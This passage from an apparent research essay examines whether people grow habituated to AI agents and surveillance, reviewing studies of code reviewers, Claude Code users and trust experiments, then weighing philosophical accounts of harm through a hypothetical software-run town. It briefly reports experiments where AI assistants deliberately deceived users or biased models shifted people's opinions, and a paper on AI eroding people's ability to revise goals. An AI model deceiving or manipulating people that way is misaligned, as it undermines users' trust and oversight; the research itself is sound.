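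Some evidence does link familiarity with comfort. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, found that people were most comfortable with the biometric technologies they knew best, and many participants in its focus groups mentioned unlocking a phone or logging in to a bank. This is consistent with the worry about Face ID. However, the comfort may have come first, as with riders in driverless cars. Participants were also most comfortable with technology that confirms who they are, for instance on their own phones, which doesn't show that they would accept a camera that searches a crowd.

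Public opinion has nevertheless become part of the case for the new law. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* said the government was encouraged by its survey findings. If exposure did raise support in future, British ministers could respond to that support much as American judges do in the feedback loop. For now, they are using public support to justify both more cameras and stricter rules.

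### Whether exposure itself changes people's minds

Hartzog and colleagues admit that psychologists need to do more research on how people get used to surveillance. They say the ideal studies would be longitudinal, like a panel survey, but they think the law should act before the results are in. Nobody seems to have published a longitudinal study since 2024 that measures whether people come to accept surveillance as it increases around them.

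Other scholars sometimes write as if the evidence were stronger. Sundquist (2023), in *Surveillance Normalization*, argues that tracking during the Covid-19 pandemic risked habituating the public to government surveillance. Sundquist's main empirical source is a set of interviews with American adults about an imaginary tracking app connected to a thermometer. The interviewees expected the app's makers to pass their data to others for profit, but went along with it for "the greater good". That sounds more like a trade-off, or perhaps digital resignation, than a fading response. The interviews also described a single app, so they couldn't show whether people would mind it less after a year of use. Sundquist acknowledges that the findings are limited in scope and scale.

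An older study, the Helsinki Privacy Experiment, came closer to providing what is missing. Researchers put cameras and microphones in the homes of ten volunteer households for six months and recorded how they used their computers, phones and televisions. They reported in 2012 that people can gradually become accustomed to surveillance even if they oppose it. Ten volunteer households can't represent a country, since people who strongly dislike cameras are unlikely to sign up. But the result resembles the finding that people stopped mentioning unusual weather while it still bothered them. A judge who looked only at how such people behave at home might conclude that they no longer expect privacy there, even though they would still say they want it.

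## Whether people who delegate more have learned to trust or stopped checking

AI agents sometimes make mistakes in work that people have to check, so researchers can test for habituation by seeing whether people still catch the mistakes. The cameras in the Helsinki homes didn't allow this test because they did no work that the households had to check.

Suppose two recruiters, Maria and Tom, each used to read thirty of the applications rejected by their screening software every week and now read five. Maria has learned how far to trust the software, because she cut back as she found fewer mistakes and still reads every rejection for senior posts, where the software does worse. Tom has habituated, because he didn't keep track of what he found and would have cut back just as much if a third of the rejections had been wrong.

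People may also check less because checking takes effort. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on AI more when its output is harder to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who should stop checking only when errors are so rare that checking takes more time than it saves. In one example, the worker believes errors are ten times rarer than they are. She saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per task but loses 45 minutes to the extra mistakes, a net loss of 33.5 minutes. If her manager timed only the checking, she would seem to have become more efficient.

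*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter, users who disagree with the agent less often, and users who don't ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. Shorter reviews and fewer disagreements are weak evidence of habituation, because both would also happen if the agent improved. It is stronger evidence if people check risky work no more closely than routine work, because someone who had learned where the agent fails would check more closely there.

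### Reviewers of AI-written code

The most direct evidence of fading checks comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A programmer or an AI agent proposes a change in a "pull request", and a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. It sorts their 11,429 reviews, written over seven months in 2025, into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time.

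| | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

A simpler comparison of the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews shows a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving and 28% became less so. The rise was clearest for GitHub Copilot, at 9.1 points. For the other three agents that Yu and colleagues compared, the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

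The reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Between January and June 2025, the share of agents' pull requests approved by reviewers in the same projects rose from 30.7% to about 39%, while the share of human-written ones fell from 37.8% to 29.1%. The agents' pull requests had not become shorter either.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. They argue that people who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as thoroughly as before.

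This argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers comment mostly when they see a problem. Suppose they leave an average of 1.4 comments on code they don't approve and none on code they do. The rise in approvals would then cut comments from 1.01 to 0.81 per review, almost all of the observed fall, even if everyone read as carefully as before. People who have learned that an agent is reliable also have good reason to check its work less.

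The study's main weakness, as its authors acknowledge, is that it didn't measure code quality over time. Companies updated the agents during 2025, and if the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues tried to test this by separating the effect of each reviewer's experience from the effect of the date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers but with the date for only 46%, which is evidence against the updates being the main cause of the rise.

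But reviewers' experience could also improve the code they see. Someone who has reviewed fifty of an agent's pull requests may have learned which jobs to give it and how to describe them. If programmers hand the easy jobs to agents and keep the hard ones, the approval rate for human code could also fall even if no one's standards changed.

The typical wait for a review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes the pull request's time in the queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. Knowing how many approved changes later needed repair would help more. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, which could be worthwhile whichever explanation is right.

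### Experienced users of Claude Code

Anthropic's February study of its own products, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is more reassuring. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does after each prompt), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

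Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also interprets the figures as oversight changing form rather than disappearing. If users had stopped paying attention, we would expect them to have interrupted less.

However, many interruptions are not about catching mistakes. When Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, it attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. In another 7%, users had got enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input.

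Interruptions may also just replace refusals. Suppose a user gets three approval requests per turn and refuses 3% of them, in line with the 97% approval rate Anthropic later reported. They would then refuse at least one request in about 9% of turns. If they switched to automatic approval, those refusals would disappear and the share of turns they interrupt would rise by only four percentage points, so they would step in less often overall.

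The comparison may also reflect who uses the product heavily more than how people change with use. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who use it that often may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

The longest stretches of unsupervised work are harder to interpret. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of a turn at the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, and Anthropic suggests that growing trust was one reason. But if people were responding to reliability, turn length should have jumped at least somewhat when a better model came out, so the smooth rise fits habituation at least as well. However, users may need weeks to find out what a new model can do, which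 would hide the jumps.

Anthropic's internal figures fit learned trust better than a lapse in checking. From August to December 2025, staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Stepping in less makes sense when the work is going better, although Claude also judged what counted as success.

Anthropic's later analysis of 400,000 sessions suggests that people who delegate more aren't generally careless. Each prompt from an expert in the subject set off about twelve actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Novices' sessions reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. But Claude judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify, so people who checked were more likely to be classed as experts. Knowing a subject well is also different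 from having used an agent for a long time.

### Separating first use from repeated use

A trial of decision software can look successful even if the software's benefit is wearing off. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a way to detect this. They define a "habituation effect" as the difference that earlier use of the software makes to people's current results with it. This is broader than what psychologists mean by habituation, because it includes getting better at using the software as well as paying less attention to it.

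Suppose a company randomly divides its recruiters into four groups and checks their decisions in week ten. These figures are invented:

| Group | Software in weeks 1–9 | Software in week 10 | Correct decisions in week 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never used it | No | No | 70% |
| New users | No | Yes | 80% |
| Regular users | Yes | Yes | 74% |
| Lost access | Yes | No | 66% |

The immediate effect is the benefit to new users, 80 − 70 = 10 points. The habituation effect is the difference between regular and new users, 74 − 80 = −6 points. Together they make up the global effect, which compares regular users with people who have never had the software:

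global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect = 10 − 6 = 4 points

A trial that compared only regular users with people who never used the software would show a gain of 4 points. The company would not learn that the software was at first more than twice as useful, or that training might recover some of the loss. The group that lost access does 4 points worse than people who never had the software, which Wang and Baiocchi call a negative skilling effect.

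To measure all of these effects, they recommend a "stepped double wedge" trial, in which some people use the software throughout, some never use it, some start at staggered times, and some stop at staggered times. Researchers can then compare all four groups from the second period onwards. In many existing trials, researchers instead decide at random for each case whether to show the software's advice. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of repeated use, because someone who works without the software today may have used it yesterday.

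In simulations, the better design needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than the case-by-case design when repeated use strongly increased people's agreement with the software. It needed about 3,700 when the increase was slight. Only 51 of the 274 randomized trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use.

A positive habituation effect wouldn't prove that people had learned, though. Suppose the software is right about 80% of applicants, and a recruiter agrees with it 70% of the time, whether or not it is right. She decides correctly when she accepts good advice or rejects bad advice, which is 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). If repetition leads her to agree 90% of the time, still whether or not it is right, she will be correct 74% of the time. Her accuracy rises by 12 percentage points because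 she uses her own judgement less and the software is more accurate than she is.

Wang and Baiocchi simulate one model that works this way and another in which people learn to agree more when the software is right and less when it is wrong. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the software was wrong. The recruiter in the example used to reject 30% of the bad advice and now rejects only 10%. Someone who had learned the software's weaknesses would reject more bad advice than before.

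The method also assumes the software stays the same throughout the trial and recommends one decision at a time. The recruiter's system gained new powers every year, so even this trial would not measure the effect of gradual delegation.

### Whether people find out about mistakes

People can learn how reliable an AI system is only if they find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. In the first two, 251 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, researchers instructed the model to always argue for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others.

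When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed consistently helpful models 67% of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful models 38% of the time and the unhelpful ones 48%, so a model's poor record did not make people less likely to follow it.

This is good evidence that people can learn from experience, but that experience isn't enough by itself. It gives little support to the idea that exposure alone builds trust, since reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. However, five short conversations are a poor test of what happens over years. The recruiter's company is more like the experiments without feedback, because nobody follows up on the rejected applicants.

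Programmers can run their code to see whether it works, but this doesn't reveal every defect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, and in two others it had a defect that made the checks fail.

Participants caught 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first half of the session. Researchers then showed them how their solutions had performed, and they caught 18 of 35 in the second half. The feedback may have taught them to check better, though practice could also explain some of the improvement.

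The timing of the visible failures also seemed to matter. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. This looks like dishabituation that wore off after a single uneventful task. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others, so the result needs repeating.

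People were poor judges of their own checking. In 79% of the cases where they missed a hidden defect and rated their confidence, the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who often delegated to agents in daily life caught neither more nor fewer defects than the others. This supports neither learning nor habituation, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

In earlier interviews for the same project, one user described learning and inattention as a single process: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This user had a reason to trust the agent at first but might not notice if it got worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that better systems can make this problem harder, because their errors are rarer and human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors.

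*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports on participants who used an AI assistant to answer questions about videos. After a period of giving helpful answers, the assistant began to deceive them. The share who asked the assistant and then checked its answer against the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos, and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones. Some people evidently noticed the change, as people who had learned to trust from experience should. But most still didn't check in this way, and more people turned to the assistant than before.

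### Changes over days and months

Longer studies give mixed results. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, questioned the same 95 software engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. The engineers' ratings of how they spent their time shifted from creating code towards verifying it. For reviewing, 40% gave a higher rating than they had six months earlier, and 23% gave a lower one.

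These engineers could be habituating even if they spend more time reviewing in total, because AI gives them more code to review and they may be giving each line less attention. The study relied on engineers' own impressions, and 82% of them had changed which tools they used in the meantime.

A small pilot at a German institute suggests that some people who delegate more may instead be resigned. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed between 21 and 36 students and staff in each of three waves over six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%, while people became less confident that they could verify its answers to hard problems. People who rely on answers they know they can't check still notice the problem, so they are closer to resigned than habituated. The participants changed from wave to wave, so the figures may partly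 reflect who took part.

Two other studies found signs of learning. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used GitHub Copilot for ten days. Their trust rose on average, and they said that correct output had raised it and wrong suggestions had lowered it. Those reasons are consistent with learning, although people can't always tell why they trust something.

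*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared 78 clinicians who had used decision software at work with 181 who had not. Wrong advice from an AI system lowered the experienced group's accuracy by 9 points and the newcomers' by 12. When the system withheld its less certain predictions, the experienced clinicians regained all their lost accuracy, while the newcomers regained only 3 points. Experience may have taught the first group when to ignore the software, but clinicians who choose to use such tools may already have been better at judging them.

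Experienced programmers also seemed to keep control of their agents in 2025. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 of them and surveyed 99, and found that they planned the agents' work and supervised it closely. Because the study covers only one year, it can't show whether the same people supervise as closely now that agents can work for much longer on their own.

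These results may differ partly because the work differed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's tendency to rely too much on automated output seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether they are accountable for mistakes. Researchers also measure different things, and according to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), they have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated use.

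Studies that follow people over time need a comparison group. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, because people also change through practice and the passage of time. A recruiter who catches fewer mistakes in December than in June may have grown used to the software, or may just have more applications to read.

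In a more decisive experiment, researchers would plant mistakes in an agent's work and record how many of them people catch as they gain experience. They could give half of the participants an agent that makes twice as many mistakes, and tell half of each group which mistakes they had missed. If the people who were told still cut back on checking equally fast with both agents, that would be strong evidence of habituation.

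## Whether a change that people come to endorse can harm them

Planted mistakes could show that people have habituated, but not whether habituation is bad for them. That question is hardest to answer when they are pleased with the outcome.

In a hypothetical town of 40,000 people, officials used to decide planning applications, benefit claims and where to send police patrols. One year the council bought software to sort the planning applications. Over the next twenty years the council approved about sixty small updates, and the software now makes nearly all of these decisions. Building permits take two days instead of four months, benefits arrive on time and burglary has halved. The council never debated whether software should run these services. Most residents would have voted against it at the start, but 94% now approve.

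Ruth, who is 65, was one of the objectors. At 45 she thought a person should decide whether her neighbours got their benefits. Her objection has since faded, although nobody argued her out of it and she never looked into the software's record. Today she would be annoyed if the council brought the officials back. Assume the software makes no hidden mistakes, since otherwise she would have an ordinary complaint about its results. Has anything bad happened to her?

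### Whether Ruth is worse off

Philosophers often define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. On the counterfactual comparative account, which Hanna defends against objections in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for someone if and only if they would have been better off without it. More exactly, the comparison is with the closest possible world in which the event doesn't occur, the one otherwise most like ours. A thief who takes your bicycle harms you because you would have been better off keeping it.

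By this standard, handing the decisions to software benefited Ruth, who would otherwise have waited longer for permits and run a higher risk of burglary. The fading of her objection, and of other people's, is a separate event. If it hadn't happened, the town might have gone one of three ways:

- The objectors stop the software, and services are worse.
- They fail to stop it and resent it for twenty years.
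- They debate it, find that it works well and adopt it deliberately.

Ruth is better off now than in either of the first two cases, so habituation benefited her compared with those cases. In the third case, she gets the same services as she does now and also takes part in the decision. Compared with that case, habituation harmed her only if taking part makes a person's life go better, and the definition doesn't settle whether it does.

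It also leaves open whose values to use. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes this puzzle for big decisions, such as having a child, that people may expect to change their values. Suppose that at 45 Ruth would have given today's town 4 out of 10 and a town still run by officials 7. At 65 she gives today's town 8 and the town run by officials 5. She is three points worse off by her old values and three points better off by her new ones. People who have got used to something will often look better off by their new values than by their old ones, so the choice of values can settle in advance whether the change counts as a harm.

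Another difficulty arises when something else would have caused the same result. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, discusses a Wisconsin case in which two separate fires joined and destroyed a man's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so whoever started one could say that the owner would have been no better off without it. A software vendor could similarly say that if it hadn't moved the town along in small steps, a rival would have.

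Perry prefers a historical test of whether one of a person's interests is in a worse condition than before. He also denies that a person's interests add up to a single total. Suppose a careless taxi driver crashes and breaks a passenger's leg, and the passenger misses a flight on which everyone dies. The passenger is better off overall, but his leg is worse than it was, so on Perry's account the driver harmed him. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) answers a related objection, that the counterfactual account makes it hard to see how anyone could harm a person while benefiting them.

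On a historical account, the town could have harmed Ruth by leaving her with less say than she had before, even though it improved most other things in her life. But this is so only if having a say is still one of her interests, and she no longer cares about it.

### Interests that depend on what people want

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, treats harm as the invasion of an interest. A person has an interest in something if they stand to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. People have welfare interests in things they need whatever their goals, such as health and enough money, even if they don't want those things. They have ulterior interests in their lasting goals, such as raising a family or writing a book, and these interests exist only because they have those goals. For ulterior interests, Feinberg writes, "if our wants were to change, our interests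 would too".

If Ruth's interest in how the town made decisions was of the second kind, the software set it back only for as long as she cared, perhaps eight years. Many of her neighbours may have had no such interest, because Feinberg doesn't think a strong desire is enough to create one. Football fans who haven't placed a bet may badly want their team to win, but few have a personal stake in the result. A resident who grumbled about the software was in a similar position, but one who had given her evenings to the planning committee for years had a lot to lose.

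This makes habituation look like the end of a harm rather than a harm. It also awkwardly implies that a council can stop harming its objectors by waiting until they no longer mind.

Feinberg offers a way around this problem in his discussion of character. He argues that corrupting someone harms them only if they already had an interest in being good. For people who have that interest, becoming worse is a loss in itself, whatever else they gain. At 45 Ruth may have wanted to remain someone who paid attention to how her town treated people. If so, losing that concern set back one of her interests, and habituation itself harmed her. This is probably the best argument that habituation itself can harm someone, but it covers only people who cared about staying concerned, and most people probably never thought about it.

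The ability to challenge official decisions might instead be a welfare interest. Anyone may one day need to dispute a refused benefit claim, whatever they want from life, so losing that ability could harm Ruth even though she doesn't miss it. But she would have lost just as much if she had kept objecting, so the harm would come from the delegation rather than from her getting used to it.

Feinberg also says that although bad luck can block an interest, only people can invade one, either deliberately or through negligence. Harm in the usual legal sense therefore requires someone to be responsible. The best candidate here is a council that never considered the combined effect of its sixty updates.

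### Being wronged without being harmed

The claim about habituation covers wrongs as well as losses, so it could be true even if Ruth is no worse off in any respect. In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, the philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues that people's sovereignty over their own affairs matters separately from harm. One of his examples is a stranger who enters your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves everything as he found it. He had no right to be there, even though you lost nothing.

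The council may have treated its residents in a similar way by making a decision that belonged to them. This is clearest if somebody did it on purpose. Suppose the town has to hold a public vote on any contract over £1 million, and an official splits a £3 million contract into sixty updates of £50,000 each. The official wrongs the residents however good the software is. If nobody realized what the updates amounted to, it is harder to say who wronged the residents, though the council may have been careless.

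In both cases the wrong is the failure to ask, and it would be just as wrong if the residents still hated the software. Habituation matters when someone claims that the residents' later approval has put things right. In law, people can often ratify what someone did in their name without permission, but generally only if they know the important facts. By that standard, residents who have never seen a list of the sixty updates have not ratified the arrangement just by being content with it. If they saw the list and still approved, the council would have a much better defence.

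### Sour grapes

In an old fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* to explain adaptive preferences, which people form because they believe some options are out of reach, rather than because of what the options are like. He contrasted this with character planning, in which people knowingly train themselves to want what they can have. For example, a runner with ruined knees might take up swimming and work at enjoying it. Elster thought that adaptive preferences, unlike character planning, undermine people's autonomy.

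Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees but thinks Elster never properly explained the difference. Colburn explains it by covert influence. A preference is covertly influenced if its cause has to stay hidden from the person in order to work. The difference can't be that one process is unconscious, because people don't consciously decide to be hungry either, and nobody thinks hunger threatens their autonomy.

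He illustrates this with a cinema that flashes adverts for ice cream, each for a single frame. People in the audience start to want ice cream and assume they want it because it is nice. Once they learn about the adverts, they either find their own reasons for wanting it or start to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. The fox is in the same position, since he can't sincerely believe that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because they are too high.

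Unlike the fox, Ruth gradually stopped objecting while the alternative was still available, because for most of the twenty years the council could have cancelled an update. That is habituation, but not yet an adaptive preference in Elster's sense. After the last planning officer retired, some residents may have started to disparage human officials because they could no longer have them. If the county offered to pay for a new planning office, those residents' approval of the software should weaken, while Ruth's probably wouldn't.

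Habituation also doesn't have to be covert. People readily admit that they have got used to a noisy street or a new kitchen, and they go on liking it. If Ruth can say that she is just used to the software and that it suits her, she still prefers it knowing the cause, so Colburn's test gives no reason to object. She fails the test if her approval depends on falsely believing that she once weighed up the software's record.

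Asking residents whether they are happy with their own attitudes isn't enough. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to stop having such disobedient wishes. Her upbringing produced the second wish, so it has no special authority over the first. Likewise, the same twenty years could have produced both Ruth's approval and her satisfaction with that approval.

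### The charge of paternalism

Much of the later work on adaptive preferences concerns people with far fewer options than Ruth. Martha Nussbaum's *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) discusses women who have adjusted to deprivation. One woman in her work on India, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln for decades and accepted that men got the better-paid jobs. Nussbaum doesn't think public policy should defer to preferences like that. She argues that everyone should have certain real opportunities, which she calls capabilities, whatever they have learned to want.

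Her list of capabilities includes being able to take part in the political choices that govern one's life. If Ruth can no longer do that, she has lost something important, and being content doesn't make up for it. But a capability is an opportunity, so residents who could change the software's rules at the next election and don't bother still have that capability.

The philosopher Serene Khader sets a different standard in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She is concerned with preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that the person would probably give up in better ones. She doesn't assume that people with such preferences lack autonomy, because someone who accepts a bad bargain may be making the best of poor options. Ruth is safe and well housed, and her preference formed while life in the town was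 improving. Khader's standard therefore gives little reason to worry about her preference, unless governing oneself is part of basic flourishing.

Critics of these theories see a risk of paternalism. If we can dismiss a preference because of how it formed, we could dismiss what poor women say they want, or what 94% of a town says. Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's account fails to show people one kind of respect they are owed. In *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, Terlazzo (2016) proposes assessing the options people have instead of the one they end up preferring. We would then ask whether Ruth could have asked a person to decide her benefit claim. If she couldn't, the town should offer better options, which it can do without anyone telling her she is deluded.

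Feinberg would also resist protecting Ruth from her own preferences. Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that for Feinberg, a benefit people wouldn't voluntarily seek is never a good reason to make something a crime. But this applies only to matters that don't directly involve other people's interests, and policing does. The town could restrict the software for the sake of the 6% who don't approve, without claiming to know better than Ruth what is good for her.

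### Freedom from unchecked power

A slave with a kind master might go for years without receiving an order he dislikes. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that the slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment and nobody would stop him. Pettit says you dominate someone to the extent that you can interfere in some of their choices as you please and get away with it. He calls the protection against this "antipower", which means having enough power of your own over those who govern you. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies Pettit's theory to AI.

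Suppose the vendor could stop Ruth's pension supplement tomorrow, and no court, councillor or auditor could find out why or reverse the decision. On Pettit's theory, the vendor dominates her even if it never stops the payment. It makes no difference whether the town introduced the software gradually or what she thinks of it. She would be just as unfree if a referendum had given the vendor unchecked power in a single day. If the residents kept effective control, they would have no complaint under this theory about having got used to the software. The theory therefore locates the harm only in delegation without adequate checks.

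Habituation can still help create domination, because checks depend on people using them. The town's charter may let any 500 residents force a review of the software, but if the vendor knows that nobody has read a report for ten years, it can interfere with little fear of being caught. Residents can be satisfied and still keep the charter's protection, as long as they would notice bad news and know what to do about it.

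*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a formal right to override a system doesn't help people who lack the practical capacity to use it. Central banks can be independent without dominating anyone partly because legislators can change their mandates, and occasionally do. The usual remedy for an institution that dominates people is to reform it, for instance by replacing its officials. But replacing officials won't help if an AI system is so much more capable than its overseers that they can't judge its decisions. The paper argues that Pettit's theory wasn't designed for this case and probably needs new work to cover it.

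### People born after the change

Sam is 18 and has never seen a planning officer. Like the recruiter who joined in the fourth year, he never had an objection that could fade.

It is hard to say that the change harmed Sam. His parents met on a housing estate that officials would have rejected and the software approved, so without the software he would not exist. On the counterfactual account, a change harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so it can't have harmed Sam. This is an instance of the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. The problem also arises for children whose parents would have met without the software, because even small changes in daily life affect when a couple conceives, and so which child they have. Historical accounts don't help much either, since Sam never had a say that he could lose.

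Feinberg's account gives a similar result. He argues that neglecting a child's moral education does not directly harm the child, as long as the child has the means to pursue his own interests. The neglect can harm the parents if they had a strong stake in how he turned out. If Sam's mother hoped to raise someone who went to council meetings, the town may have harmed her rather than Sam.

Nussbaum and Pettit avoid these difficulties because they don't compare Sam with anyone's past. If he has no real opportunity to influence the software, or no protection against it, he lacks something everyone should have. This advantage is important because after another fifty years almost everyone in the town will be like Sam.

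Growing up with an arrangement doesn't in itself make it illegitimate, just as the British monarchy isn't illegitimate merely because people born under it didn't choose it. It also doesn't prevent people from objecting. Most suffragettes had grown up in a country where women had never voted in national elections, but they could see that men voted and that women elsewhere had begun to. Sam may need something similar, such as a neighbouring town that still employs planning officers. He also needs a way to change the arrangement if he decides it is wrong.

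### Whether people would accept the process if they saw it

If people can change their values in good and bad ways, there should be a test to tell the two kinds of change apart. One candidate is whether people would accept the process that changed their values if someone showed it to them.

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that a change in someone's values is authentic only if they could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise they can't judge whether it fits the rest of who they are. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with help from a language model that was biased for or against it. The writers' opinions shifted towards the model's. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, compared with 30% when it didn't. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026)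 reports that short conversations changed how harshly people judged immoral acts, and that the change lasted at least 14 days.

Both experiments concern persuasion, which is different from getting used to something. They would apply more directly if the town's software also wrote the newsletter that explained its decisions.

Deliberate influence can pass the test. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that societies accept some efforts to change what people want, such as programmes to reduce smoking. The purpose of an anti-smoking poster is obvious, and many smokers welcome the help.

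The test is flawed because it relies on the judgment of someone the process has already changed. If Ruth sees a record of how her objection faded, she may shrug because she likes where she ended up, and a thoroughly brainwashed cult member might do the same. A stricter test would ask whether she would accept the same process if it had led somewhere she dislikes. For example, sixty small updates might have got her used to police searching homes without a warrant. If that possibility disturbs her, she has a reason to reconsider her present approval. If she had checked the software's record every year, she could reply that the process would have alerted her to anything that bad.

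*Who's in Charge?* (2026) has working criteria for classifying real conversations with AI. A user counts as having learned, rather than having had their values distorted, if they reflect on the AI's view, integrate it thoughtfully and feel that the new view is authentically theirs. Ruth feels that her view is her own, but she never reflected on the AI's. She also has no regrets, so a researcher who looked only for regret would miss her case.

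Her first reaction may not deserve special authority either. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) notes that people often construct their preferences as they go, so later ones may be better formed. It concludes that telling legitimate changes from illegitimate ones requires understanding what caused them. Neither the town's 94% approval nor Bostrom and Ord's reversal test can show what caused the change.

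### Whether people can still go back

Another test is whether people can still reverse the change. Nora Ammann, in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The town's software might prevent a legitimate change if it still applied tastes from the year the council bought it and kept rejecting blocks of flats long after most residents had come to want them.

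*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes how an AI system might faithfully pursue the goal someone gave it while gradually reducing their ability to revise that goal. The paper distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system has induced from living by a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, call the end point of such a process "preference inversion". It requires that people prefer to go on delegating, can no longer do the task adequately themselves, and deny or play down the loss. If they can still do the task, or accurately recognize what they have given up, the researchers count their preference as rational delegation. The theory has no new data behind it, but its conditions are specific enough to apply. The town meets all three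 if it prefers the software, has nobody left who can assess a benefit claim, and insists that it has lost nothing.

"Habituation to Autonomous AI as a Harm in Its Own Right" accepts that people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but the problem is the delay. If the benefits software failed in January and new staff were ready in June, claimants would go five months without reliable payments.

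Reversibility can be too strict a test. Someone who has learned to read can't go back to seeing letters as meaningless shapes, and nobody thinks that makes literacy suspect. Buijsman and colleagues similarly allow that a programmer who writes better code with the AI may become somewhat less able to code unaided without any real loss. The test can also be too lenient, because a cult may leave its doors unlocked and still keep its members by making sure that none of them wants to leave. The town should therefore ask separately whether it could restore the old arrangement and whether residents are still able to want it back.

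The two tests can give different results. In one version of the town, the residents have seen the full record of how their attitudes changed, they know that nobody could take over from the software, and they are content with that. In another, they don't know why they stopped objecting, but the council still employs enough planners and benefits officers to take the work back within a month.

If only Ruth's life were at stake, the first town would seem better, because she would have accepted her situation knowingly. But she can't accept it on Sam's behalf. He would inherit whatever the first town can no longer undo, whereas in the second he could learn what happened and change it. When a whole community has to live with a decision, being able to reverse it probably matters more than knowing how people came to approve of it.

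## What laws and institutions can do to counter habituation

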